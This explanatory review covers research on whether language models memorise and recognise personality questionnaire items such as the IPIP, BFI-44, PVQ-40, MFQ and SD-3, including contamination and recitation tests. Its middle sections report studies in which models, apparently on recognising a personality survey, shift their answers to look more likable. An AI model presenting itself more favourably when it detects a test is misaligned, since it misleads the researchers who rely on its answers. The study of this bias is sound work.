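# Evidence that language models recognize and reproduce personality inventory items

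## What an inventory contains and what it means for a model to know it

A personality inventory is a questionnaire of short statements about oneself, such as "I am the life of the party". A person rates how well each statement fits, and a scorer adds up the ratings to get scores for traits such as extraversion. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models learn by predicting words in large collections of text, much of it from the web. Many inventories appear in full on web pages and in papers, often with the scoring instructions, so a model's training text may already include the inventory it is tested on. Researchers have tried to find out how much of an inventory a model can reproduce, and how much of its apparent knowledge could come from understanding the statements rather than memorizing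 them.

### Items, traits and the scoring key

Each statement in an inventory is an item. Short inventories have around a dozen items and the most famous have hundreds, because a single answer is a poor measure of anyone. Reliability is the degree to which scores repeat from one occasion to the next, and it rises as items are added. According to *Personality Tests*, a chapter from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, a ten-item test with a reliability of 0.60 would reach 0.75 with twenty items of the same quality and 0.86 with forty.

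Most inventories that researchers give to language models measure the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. Caron and Srivastava (2022) describe the five in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*. Extraverted people are outgoing and energetic, agreeable people are kind and value getting along with others, and conscientious people are organized and self-disciplined. Emotionally stable people are less anxious and feel negative emotions less easily. Many inventories measure the opposite end of this trait, called neuroticism. People high in openness to experience are imaginative and willing to try new things.

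The five traits came from factor analysis, a technique for finding questions that people tend to answer alike. When researchers applied it to many people's answers, five groups of questions kept appearing. *Traits and tangles* (von Bergen and Diestel, 2024) points out that the traits are interpretations of these statistical factors, and test writers then wrote new questions to fit the interpretations. This history matters for testing language models because Big Five test writers usually chose items whose wording makes the trait plain.

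The examples below come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a website with more than 3,000 items and over 250 scales, all in the public domain. Its sample questionnaire, printed in full in *New IPIP 50 item scale*, has ten items for each of the five traits. Respondents describe themselves as they generally are now by choosing one of five answers, from "Very Inaccurate" (1) to "Very Accurate" (5).

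Turning those answers into trait scores takes a scoring key, the rule that assigns each item to a trait and fixes the direction in which it counts. In the IPIP questionnaire the key consists of a small mark after each item. "Am the life of the party" carries the mark 1+, meaning that it belongs to trait 1, Extraversion, and that agreement raises the score. "Don't talk a lot" carries 1−. It belongs to Extraversion too, but agreement lowers the score, which makes it a reverse-keyed item. Under the rule in the International Personality Item Pool's *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores*, a scorer gives "Very Inaccurate" 1 point on a positively keyed item and 5 points on a reverse-keyed one, and so on through the scale. For a scale of K points that starts at 1, the rule for reverse-keyed items comes down to one formula:

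points = K + 1 − answer

Suppose a fairly sociable person answers 4 to "Am the life of the party" and 2 to "Don't talk a lot" on a 5-point scale. The first item is positively keyed, so it scores 4. The second is reverse-keyed, so it scores 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, which brings the total to 8 out of a possible 10. Without the reversal, the total would be 4 + 2 = 6, the same as for someone who marked the midpoint twice, and it would no longer show that the person is sociable. On a 7-point scale, the formula is 8 − answer, so 1 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 1.

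The pool mixes positively keyed and reverse-keyed items to make respondents attend to the content, and the mixture also reduces the error in their scores when they don't. Extraversion has five items of each kind, so a respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, halfway between the lowest possible total of 10 and the highest of 50. Other traits are less evenly balanced. Eight of the ten items for Trait 4, Emotional Stability, describe its absence ("Get stressed out easily", "Often feel blue"), so the same respondent would score only 18. An item's direction also depends partly on what the inventory's author calls the trait. If a researcher renamed Emotional Stability neuroticism, all ten items would reverse direction with their wording unchanged.

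### Five kinds of knowledge

Saying that a language model "knows" an inventory can mean several things, and some can be true of a model without the others. One way to sort them is to ask whether a careful reader of English who had never seen the inventory could do the same task. If so, a model's success is not evidence of memory, even if the model did learn from a copy of the test.

Verbatim recall, reproducing an item's published wording without being shown it, is the hardest task for someone who has never seen the inventory, because the inventory's name doesn't reveal the wording of its items. Short items can sometimes be matched by luck. Someone trying to write statements about extraversion might produce "Start conversations", which is item 21 of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) questionnaire. One such match proves little, but a run of matches in the published order would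 be very hard to explain without memory. Published versions can also differ, because the IPIP sets no standard order for its scales and lets users edit the wording. Its site has "Am the life of the party", for example, while Caron and Srivastava have "I am the life of the party", so a tester has to decide beforehand how much difference to accept.

Keyword completion, in which the model supplies one important word that a tester has masked, is easier, though how much easier depends on the item. Almost any English speaker can finish "Am the life of the …", because the phrase is an idiom. The word "imagination" is nearly as easy to guess after "Have a vivid …". "Use … words" is harder, since "long" and "big" fit as well as the published "difficult", and few people who hadn't seen the inventory would complete "Am … in my work" with "exacting". An average success rate over a whole inventory therefore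 combines items that can be guessed from common phrases with items that test memory. A model gives better evidence of memory when it produces the published word for an item where several words would make sense.

Instrument recognition can mean identifying the type of test an item comes from or naming the particular inventory, which is much harder. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, the type of test is clear at a glance from a list of questions with yes-or-no answers or a numeric scale, and a few statements about moods and parties suggest that the test measures personality. But there are probably thousands of personality tests, many with near-identical items, and "Worry about things" could belong to any number of them. A newcomer could name the source only by guessing a famous inventory, which would sometimes be right because testers tend to use famous ones.

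In item–trait matching, the model sees an item and chooses the trait it measures from a list. This mostly requires understanding the item and the trait names. A reader who knows what the five trait names mean will easily assign "Follow a schedule" to conscientiousness. A few items are less clear. "Make people feel at ease" sounds like extraversion but counts toward agreeableness, while "Feel comfortable around people" counts toward extraversion, though some readers would expect agreeableness. Even so, someone who has never seen the inventory could score well across the fifty items.

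Other inventories would be a much better test of whether a model knows the scoring rules. The scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire, were built by comparing the answers of diagnosed patients with those of other people and keeping whatever items separated the groups, even if the connection wasn't obvious. Answering "False" to "I sometimes tease animals", for example, raises a person's depression score. Preferring a shower to a bath counts toward empathy. Nobody could deduce these rules from the wording of the items, so a model that stated them correctly would almost certainly be drawing on text about the test.

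The last kind of knowledge is an item's direction, meaning whether agreement raises or lowers the score. Testers can check it by option scoring, in which the model states how many points each answer earns. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has memorized the key, because a reader who knows the trait can work out the direction of most Big Five items. Talking little is the opposite of extraversion, for example, and reversing the score takes only a subtraction. The reader does need to know the scale's name, since agreement that raises a Neuroticism score lowers an Emotional Stability score. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have misread the item. Caron and Srivastava gave the 50 IPIP items to BERT and GPT-2, two small early models, and preceded them with a statement such as "I am never the life of the party". The scores mostly moved in the direction that the statement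 implied. Some moved the opposite way, which Caron and Srivastava suspected was due to double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself".

These comparisons roughly rank the tasks by how much they depend on memory. Reproducing an item's exact wording and naming its inventory are hard without memory, filling in masked words falls in between, and identifying the trait an item measures and the direction in which it is scored depends largely on understanding. A model could identify both the trait and the direction perfectly with no memory of the inventory.

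### Exposure, recall and effect

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which may affect the model's results on the test. The term covers three linked claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The exposure claim is that the material was in the training data. For well-known inventories this is very likely, though what a model could have learned depends on the page. The IPIP questionnaire prints each item's wording, trait and direction on the same line, so one copy contains nearly everything. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, a page about a 44-item questionnaire, lists the items for each trait by number only (1, 6, 11 and so on for extraversion) and marks the reverse-keyed ones in bold. A model that learned from that page alone would have no item wording, and if software had first converted the page to plain text, the model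 couldn't have learned which items were reverse-keyed either.

A model may have seen an inventory in training without being able to recite it on request. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly with each passage, and the model can't later repeat most passages word for word. However, if a model accurately recites unpredictable wording, that is strong evidence that the wording was in its training data.

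What a model has learned about an inventory may also affect its answers, which is what matters to someone who wants to use its trait scores. A model might recite an item perfectly and still rate itself as it would on a new item with the same meaning. To show an effect, a researcher has to compare answers to familiar items with answers to unfamiliar ones that measure the same thing. A model that has absorbed many descriptions of a typical personality profile could also reproduce that profile without being able to quote a single item.

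### Suspicion before measurement

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg raised the problem early, in *Who is GPT-3?* (2022). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a questionnaire about values and the 60 items of the HEXACO, an inventory that adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a version of the other five. They presented each item separately and collected 100 responses to it at each level of randomness, except the level at which the model's answers do not vary. GPT-3's average HEXACO scores resembled those of human samples. But the researchers cautioned that GPT-3 had plausibly seen both questionnaires in training, so the patterns "may be artefacts of exposure to the material". They also raised the possibility that the model had learned the expected profile from the scientific literature. Both explanations predict human-like scores, as does the hypothesis that the model has some stable character of its own,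 so the scores alone could not show which was correct.

They could not check, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data in enough detail. They proposed using unpublished or reworded items instead, but recognized that a new set would lack the years of supporting studies that lead psychologists to trust an inventory. Hagendorff (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, a programme for studying language models with psychological methods, likewise advised researchers to avoid contamination, including in questionnaires.

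In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023 that had given psychological tests to language models. The tests covered reasoning, creativity and anxiety as well as personality. Löhn and colleagues drew seven requirements from the professional standards for testing people, one of which is that the test-taker must not have seen the material beforehand. Nine of the 25 studies did not address this requirement, including several that had used personality tests, among them those led by Li, Serapio-García and Song. Seven others, including the one by Miotto and colleagues, discussed it but took no action. The remaining nine reworded the test or wrote new material.

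Contamination was difficult to check because 20 of the studies included GPT-3 or a later OpenAI model, 17 of those tested no other models, and companies rarely let outsiders inspect the training data of such models. Löhn and colleagues concluded that the strength of contamination was unknown. They also found that most of the studies that altered their tests had not shown that the altered versions still measured the same thing.

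They credited one exception, a 2023 study of anxiety questionnaires by Coda-Forno and colleagues. The study compared a model's answers to original and reworded items and found a significant correlation between the two sets and no significant difference in the final score. This is evidence about effect, the hardest of the three claims to test, and it counts against the idea that memory of the exact wording was driving the score. The model may still have recognized the questionnaire by its meaning, since the reworded items were still recognizably about anxiety.

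Papers continued to discuss contamination in general terms for some time after the review. *The Personality Illusion* (September 2025) still listed potential contamination among the concerns particular to language models. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (October 2025) was the first to measure it systematically for psychological inventories.

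## Recognizing a personality test from five questions

An earlier experiment tested a narrower ability, whether a model can tell that a handful of questions come from a personality survey. It appears in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024, PNAS Nexus), which mainly studies social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People show this bias on personality questionnaires, since most would rather seem calm and organized than anxious and careless. Salecha and colleagues suspected that language models do the same once they have seen enough questions to work out what the survey is about.

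### One question at a time, or twenty

The researchers used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the IPIP, whose scales serve as proxies for those of the NEO-PI-R, a commercial test. The models answered on a 5-point scale and received much the same instructions as human participants, with one addition, a request to reply with exactly as many numbers as questions.

Salecha and colleagues varied how many questions a model saw at once. They divided the questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 questions and opened a new chat session for each batch, so the model had no access to items from earlier batches. The whole questionnaire takes 100 sessions at one question per batch and five sessions at 20 per batch. If a model had a fixed way of answering each item, both batch sizes would give the same scores apart from random variation, which the researchers averaged out over 30 trials.

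They tested eight models: OpenAI's text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The paper dates all the experiments to August–December 2023, but this can't be right for every model, because the Claude 3 versions it lists are dated 29 February 2024.

### What the models identified

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the source of the questions. Given five questions picked at random from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%.

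Five random items reveal more about the questionnaire than one might expect. It has 20 items for each trait, so five random items will cover three or four of the traits on average.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing what the models had to do. Salecha and colleagues put their survey prompts in a supplement and posted the conversations and codebooks online, but their main text gives neither the wording of the source question nor the rule for marking answers. If the question was open-ended, someone had to decide whether "a psychological questionnaire" or "a self-assessment" counted as correct. If the models chose from a list of four sources, guessing would have produced 25%, and GPT-3.5's 45% would be only modestly better than chance.

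The main text also does not report a control with questions from other kinds of survey. A model that answers "a personality survey" whenever it sees short statements about oneself would score 100% on this test, but it would give the same answer to five items about job satisfaction. A recognition rate of 90% would be strong evidence of recognition if the model made that mistake with 10% of other surveys, but almost no evidence if it did so with 85%. The lower rates for PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 show that those two models did not give the answer automatically, but the models that scored above 90% might have.

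Later accounts of the study describe the recognition in different terms. *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says the models inferred that they were filling in a survey on psychological traits. In an interview for PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, two of the researchers said the models recognized "a Big Five personality test". The published rates are for the less specific task of identifying a personality survey.

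### Reading the trait from the sentence

Identifying the type of test takes no memory of the items. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check how much the wording alone reveals in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to compare each item from several personality and values questionnaires with short definitions of the traits and values. The closest definition was the correct one for 77–81% of the items. The encoder had learned from large collections of text, but this task only required matching by meaning, such as matching "has a forgiving nature" to a definition of agreeableness.

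Song and colleagues ran the same comparison on a set of everyday questions with possible replies. An earlier study had linked each reply to traits by finding which people felt it resembled their own thinking. One scenario, about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, is related to agreeableness but contains no word that suggests it. On these everyday questions, the encoder was right only 11–26% of the time. Language models showed the same contrast when Song and colleagues gave them an item and a definition and asked whether the item measured what was defined. On a scale where 1 is perfect, seven models averaged 0.83 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and 0.09 for the everyday scenarios. This test penalizes a model that answers yes to every pair, a control missing from the main text of the recognition experiment.

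These results are about which trait an item measures, not what kind of survey it comes from. But if a single statement reveals its trait this clearly, inferring from five of them that the survey is about personality is a small further step.

### How the answers moved

Recognition matters more because it is connected with the answers. When the number of questions per batch rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on the 5-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Salecha and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores moved by about 1.2 human standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, a press summary in Neuroscience News, compares this with an average person suddenly pretending to have a more desirable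 personality than 85% of the population.

A tendency to agree with everything could produce part of this pattern, because agreeing with "I am the life of the party" also makes the respondent look good. To check, Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed. Indiscriminate agreement would then lower scores on extraversion and the other admired traits. GPT-4's scores still moved toward the desirable end, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 1.22, and the researchers concluded that agreement could not be the whole explanation. But the reversed items contained negations, and a model that misread some of them would also show a smaller shift.

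The best evidence that recognition affects the answers comes from another condition, in which the prompt identified the task as a Big Five personality survey. GPT-4's scores then moved toward the desirable end even when it saw only one question, by about as much as they did with five questions and no announcement. The baseline for this shift also used one question, so the announcement must have caused it. This doesn't show that GPT-4 inferred from the larger batches that it was taking a personality survey, or that such an inference caused the whole shift there.

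Salecha and colleagues also noted that recognition and the size of the shift seemed correlated across models. The table lists the models' recognition rates beside the average shift between 1 and 10 questions per batch.

| Model | Identified a personality survey from five items | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | over 90% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | over 90% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 | over 90% | 0.62 (Opus), 0.29 (Haiku) |
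| PaLM 2 | 55% | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 0.48 |

Recognizing the survey correlates only loosely with shifting toward desirable answers. PaLM 2 identified the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but shifted less. The main text gives a single recognition figure for both versions of Claude 3. If that figure applies to Haiku, then Haiku nearly always recognized the survey but shifted less than the two models that often failed to. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were also among the larger and newer models in the study, which tend to be better at many things, so they could be good at identifying surveys and prone to desirable answers for separate reasons.

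Larger batches could also change the answers without any recognition of the survey. A model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, so if the first few describe a sociable, calm respondent, later ones may follow because they fit. Some of GPT-4's results suggest that this contributes. It already identified the survey more than 90% of the time from five questions, yet its shift grew from 1.06 standard deviations at ten questions to about 1.2 at twenty, when recognition had little room to improve. Placing a single personality item at the start of a long batch could separate the two explanations, because the rest of the batch would be visible but there would be no earlier answers to match.

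In the Neuroscience News summary, the researchers attribute models' preference for desirable answers to the last stage of training, in which people choose the responses they like best. Song and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that questionnaire scores for prosocial qualities rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. That fits the explanation, although instruction tuning covers more than learning from people's preferences.

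### What happens when the wording changes

To check whether the models were relying on memorized items, Salecha and colleagues reworded each item by hand, keeping its meaning, and found a similar shift. Shuffling the items also made little difference. The shift therefore doesn't depend on the published wording or order. As with the reworded anxiety questionnaires, though, the models could still have recognized the survey by its meaning.

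Song and colleagues changed the items more drastically, rewriting the BFI-44 to hide the trait while keeping what each item was supposed to measure and the direction in which it was scored. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The language models' average score for identifying the traits fell from 0.85 to 0.68. With the original items, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the questionnaire, which means that items for the same trait tended to get similar scores. With the rewritten items, it explained 24%, compared with about 9% for random grouping.

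The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models respond more to an item's visible meaning than to its exact wording. The drop may also have occurred because the new items measure their traits less purely. For example, someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished may be tiresome as well as talkative. Less pure items would make the answers less consistent even for a respondent who recognized none of them.

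Memory could still play a more general part. Salecha and colleagues expected the same bias on other questionnaires that are as popular as the Big Five, and so as common in training data, but thought it might not occur with less familiar ones. A model could show this pattern if it had learned from articles about personality tests that people admire certain results, even if it had never seen the items themselves.

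### Newer models and the missing name

All the models in the recognition experiment are now several generations old, and later work has mostly studied the bias rather than the recognition. O'Malley, in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the comparison to GPT-4o, o1 and the smaller versions of both, using four questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Each model completed 100 "naïve" trials, with the items presented separately, and 100 "informed" trials, with the full questionnaire. These labels assume that a single item doesn't reveal the questionnaire's purpose, which is doubtful for depression, since one question about feeling hopeless may be enough.

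*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compares how nine instruction-tuned models, playing invented people with known personalities, answer when told to be honest and when told to make a good impression. The answers consistently differed by a large amount on ordinary rating scales, but by much less when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. This shows how much scores can change when a prompt asks for a good impression, but a model can follow that instruction without recognizing a test.

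The closest parallel in current models to the batches is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), in which models answered 68 workplace items as Lithuanian employees. For five of the 37 models, the study compared presenting all the items together with presenting them by questionnaire or in 12 separate subscales. The subscales average between five and six items, about the number from which GPT-4 could already identify a personality survey. The study therefore lacks the condition that made the earlier experiment informative, a single item presented alone.

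Published tests that require a model to name the particular inventory are hard to find. Such a test would have to require a more specific answer than "personality survey", and those answers could be awkward to mark. For the 100 IPIP items that Salecha and colleagues used, "the IPIP" is correct, "the NEO-PI-R" names the commercial test that the items approximate, and "the Big Five Inventory" is a different questionnaire about the same traits. A tester would also need items from lesser-known inventories and some newly written ones, to catch models that guess a famous source.

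## Reciting items from the inventory's name and an item number

Salecha and colleagues showed models a few items and asked where they came from. A harder test is to give a model an inventory's name and an item number and ask for the item's wording. Jongwook Han and three colleagues at Seoul National University gave this test to 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They posted the paper in October 2025, revised it in January 2026 and published it that March in the Findings of EACL 2026, the proceedings of a European conference on computational linguistics. The revision uses a different method from the first version to score the recitation test. Both sets of scores are useful because the two methods produce different kinds of error.

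### The models, the inventories and the tasks

Eight of the models are OpenAI's, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. Three each come from Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu's GLM and Google's Gemini families, and two each come from Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1. The newest date from 2025. Han and colleagues used all the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. They estimated the total cost at about $50, so other researchers could easily repeat the work.

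Of the four inventories, only the BFI-44 measures the Big Five. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) contains 40 short descriptions of people's goals. Respondents judge how much each person resembles them, and their answers are scored for ten values, such as security and hedonism. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. It has 30 scored items and two more used to detect careless respondents. The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

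Han and colleagues chose these four inventories because researchers often give them to language models. All four are in English and free for non-commercial academic research, so any of the 21 models could have been trained on any of them. The study includes no obscure or newly written questionnaire that every model should fail on, so it cannot show directly how a model would score on items that were not in its training data.

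Each model was given five tasks: reciting an item from the inventory's name and the item's number, filling in a masked keyword, matching items to traits, stating how many points each answer earns, and choosing the answer that would produce a requested score. Recitation is the best of the five for detecting memory, and the only one in which the model sees none of the item's wording. Most models did badly on it.

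### What a newcomer could do with a number

The prompt gave the inventory's name and the item's number, counting from 1, and asked for the item's exact full wording. The model had to output only the item, keeping the original wording, casing and punctuation "if you know it". The prompt gave no instruction for a model that did not know the item. Some models guessed and others declined, which had a large effect on their scores.

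Someone who had never seen the PVQ-40 could not tell what its item 23 is about, beyond the questionnaire's general subject. An item number in the BFI-44 is a little more informative, because the first 40 items cycle through extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness in that order. This order appears in the scoring key printed in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, on Michigan Technological University's website. A model that had learned the key without the items could work out that item 13 concerns conscientiousness. It might then write "Is dependable", which is close in meaning to the published "Is a reliable worker".

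This shortcut helps only a little. Conscientiousness has nine items, on subjects as different as laziness, planning and distraction. Even a model that had memorized all nine, but not their order, would guess the right one for number 13 only one time in nine.

### Counting edits

In the first version of the paper, Han and colleagues scored replies by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They divided this distance by the average length of the inventory's items so that inventories with long items would not score worse than those with short ones. A perfect recitation scores 0, and there is no upper limit.

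Item 14 of the BFI-44 is "Can be tense". If a model replies "Can be moody", which is item 29, turning "moody" into "tense" takes five character substitutions. The inventory's items average about 26 characters, excluding their shared opening, "I see myself as someone who", so the score is 5 ÷ 26, or about 0.19.

Now suppose another model replies "I see myself as someone who can be tense". The item and wording are correct, but if the marker's copy leaves out "I see myself as someone who", the reply needs 28 deletions and a capital letter. It then scores 29 ÷ 26, or about 1.1, which is much worse than the score for the wrong item.

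Refusals worsen the score even more. "I don't know the exact wording of that item" scores at least 1.2 against "Can be tense", and a polite paragraph of 250 characters scores more than 9. A model that returned nothing would average exactly 1, because the penalty for each missing item equals the item's length.

The 21 models averaged 1.92 over the four inventories, nearly twice the score of an empty response, and higher scores are worse. Much of this comes from a few models that gave long responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 on the BFI-44, 9.9 on the MFQ and 13.5 on the SD-3, but 0.68 on the PVQ-40. Han and colleagues counted refusals for the revision and found that this model had declined 71%, 97% and 99% of requests on the first three inventories and none on the PVQ-40. The average for all 21 models on the BFI-44 is 1.58, or 0.97 without the two Claude models.

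Edit distance is also a poor way to rank the concise models. On the BFI-44, GPT-4.1-nano, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 0.69 and GPT-5 scored 0.83, where lower is better. GPT-5 is far ahead on the revised marks. If GPT-5 added the items' shared opening to most of its replies, that alone could explain its poor score. GPT-4.1-nano could have benefited from short guesses that happened to share letters and small words with the published items.

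### Comparing meanings

For the revision, Han and colleagues ran each request three times, with some randomness in the models' word choice. The first version had used a single run with the randomness turned off. They then used a smaller model, GPT-5.2-mini, to filter out refusals, and compared each remaining reply with the published item by embedding similarity.

An embedding is the list of numbers that a sentence encoder, such as the one Song and colleagues used, produces for a text. The usual way to compare two such lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

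similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line removes the effect of their sizes. Identical texts score 1, and texts with little in common score near 0.

Han and colleagues preferred this measure because a model may paraphrase an item it has learned. "Talks a lot" now earns credit for "Is talkative", and the measure no longer penalizes long replies more than short ones. However, the test no longer strictly measures verbatim recall. Embeddings can also place opposites close together because they share a subject, so "Tends to be quiet" may earn some credit for "Is talkative".

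The models' recitations averaged 0.31. For comparison, Han and colleagues also scored short definitions of the trait or value that each item measures. The definition for a psychopathy item, for instance, mentions callousness and poor self-control. These definitions averaged 0.32, so on average the recitations were no closer to the published items than the definitions were.

| Inventory | Edit distance, first version (lower is better) | Embedding similarity, revision (higher is better) | Similarity of a trait definition |
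|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| PVQ-40 | 1.16 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MFQ | 2.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| SD-3 | 2.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| All four | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Han and colleagues infer that the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 show more contamination than the other two, probably because they are easier to find online and more common in research on language models. The raw similarities for recitation are consistent with this. But the definitions also score higher on the PVQ-40 than on any other inventory, which suggests that its items are easier to approximate without knowing them. The models score slightly higher than the definitions on the SD-3 and the BFI-44, slightly lower on the PVQ-40 and much lower on the MFQ. Ranked by this difference, the PVQ-40 drops from first place to third.

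The definition is harder to beat than it looks, however, because whoever picks the definition for item 13 already knows which trait the item measures, while the model is given only the number. A model that recited a genuine item from the wrong place in the list could easily score below the definition, even though it had clearly memorized part of the inventory. Comparing each item with the others in the same inventory would be more informative, because it would show how much similarity comes from the inventory's style and subject alone. A model that scored above that level would have to have learned something about the particular item.

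### GPT-5 and the others

The averages over 21 models hide large differences between them. The revision also rates each model's replies on a 6-point similarity scale, again leaving out refusals. On the BFI-44, these ratings separate the models much more clearly than the embeddings do.

| Model | Rating on the 6-point scale | Embedding similarity | Requests refused | Edit distance, first version |
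|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.74 | 0.67 | 14.4% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.63 | 0.53 | 71.2% | 9.93 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.32 | 0.57 | 0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.07 | 0.58 | 1.5% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.92 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.44 | 12.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.68 | 0.37 | 9.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.50 | 0.29 | 98.5% | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 97.7% | 2.83 |

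GPT-5 answered about 113 of its 132 requests (44 items, three times each), and its answers averaged 5.74 out of a maximum of 6. If its wrong answers earned about 1.8, as other models' replies typically did, more than nine in ten of its answers must have earned a 6. GPT-5 could not have achieved this by understanding English or by knowing how the traits rotate, since the rotation still leaves eight or more possible items for each number. It must have learned which item has which number. Because the rating measures similarity, some replies may have differed from the published wording, but items as short as "Is reserved" leave little room for that.

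Its embedding similarity of 0.67 looks low for such a high rating. The shared opening may again be the reason, since adding or omitting it changes the embedding but not the item. GPT-5's results on the SD-3 also suggest this, with a lower rating of 4.18 but a slightly higher embedding similarity of 0.70.

The scores for GLM-4.5 and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. An average near 3 could mean that most replies were half right, or that about a third were exact and the rest were no better than other models' guesses. The second possibility is far more serious for a researcher who wants to know whether a model has memorized items. A count of exact matches would show which is correct.

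The other 17 models show little sign of recall. Sixteen have average ratings between 1.5 and about 2.0, and Llama 3.1 405B averages 1.0. Their embedding similarities average about 0.30, a little below the definition's 0.32. GPT-4o has a higher similarity, 0.44, but its rating of 1.77 suggests that its replies were on the right subject without reproducing the items.

GPT-5 could recite nearly all of the BFI-44 by number, but it was not much better than the other models on two other widely used questionnaires, with ratings of 2.77 on the PVQ-40 and 2.12 on the MFQ. The model's size and training date alone can't explain this difference, since they are the same for every inventory.

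### What refusals do to the marks

Removing the refusals solved the problem of long replies but left some scores based on very few answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of the BFI-44 requests, which leaves two answers out of 132. The paper gives the model's rating as 1.50, plus or minus 6.35, a margin wider than the scale. Llama 3.1 405B's rating of 1.00 comes from three answers, and GPT-4o's similarity of 0.37 on the MFQ comes from one.

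Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.9% of the requests to recite MFQ items, so its scores cover only three answers out of 96. Those answers had an embedding similarity of 0.95, the highest for any model on any of the four inventories, and a perfect rating of 6.00. All three received identical scores, and there were three runs, so the model most likely recited one item correctly in each run and refused the other 31. The similarity table alone would make it look like the model that knows the MFQ best.

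The filter also counts replies such as "I don't have enough information" as refusals, so it groups a model that doesn't know an item with one that knows it but won't reproduce it. Those replies are excluded from the rating, while wrong guesses are counted. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore get very different ratings if one guessed more readily.

If every refusal were given the lowest mark, GPT-5's rating on the BFI-44 would drop from 5.74 to about 5.1, still far ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's would drop from 4.63 to about 2.0, level with the models that show no recall. Its 38 answers are good evidence that it could recall some of the items, but they don't show whether it could also recall many of those it refused to recite.

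Its behaviour on the PVQ-40 makes the refusals even harder to interpret. It answered every request for that inventory, with an average rating of 1.98, so it seems to have guessed freely. A model that declined whenever it was unsure would have refused those requests. A reluctance to reproduce published text doesn't fit well either, unless it applied only to the other three questionnaires.

A tester could reduce the problem by telling the models to guess when unsure and reporting how many items in the whole inventory each one got right. Asking separately for a model's confidence in each answer would show which answers were more than guesses.

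### Knowing the words and knowing the number

To answer correctly, a model must have learned both the wording of the items and their order. People who know a poem by heart often can't recite the fourteenth line without counting through the first thirteen, and some language models have the same difficulty with inventory items.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, could memorize paragraphs without being able to reliably retrieve a sentence by its position. They trained it on Wikipedia paragraphs, each labeled with a title or number, until it had memorized them. Given the label, it could recite 85–95% of the test paragraphs exactly from the beginning. When asked for a particular sentence by its position, it was right only 34.5% of the time, mostly on first sentences. When it recited the whole paragraph before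 answering, its accuracy rose to 98.5%.

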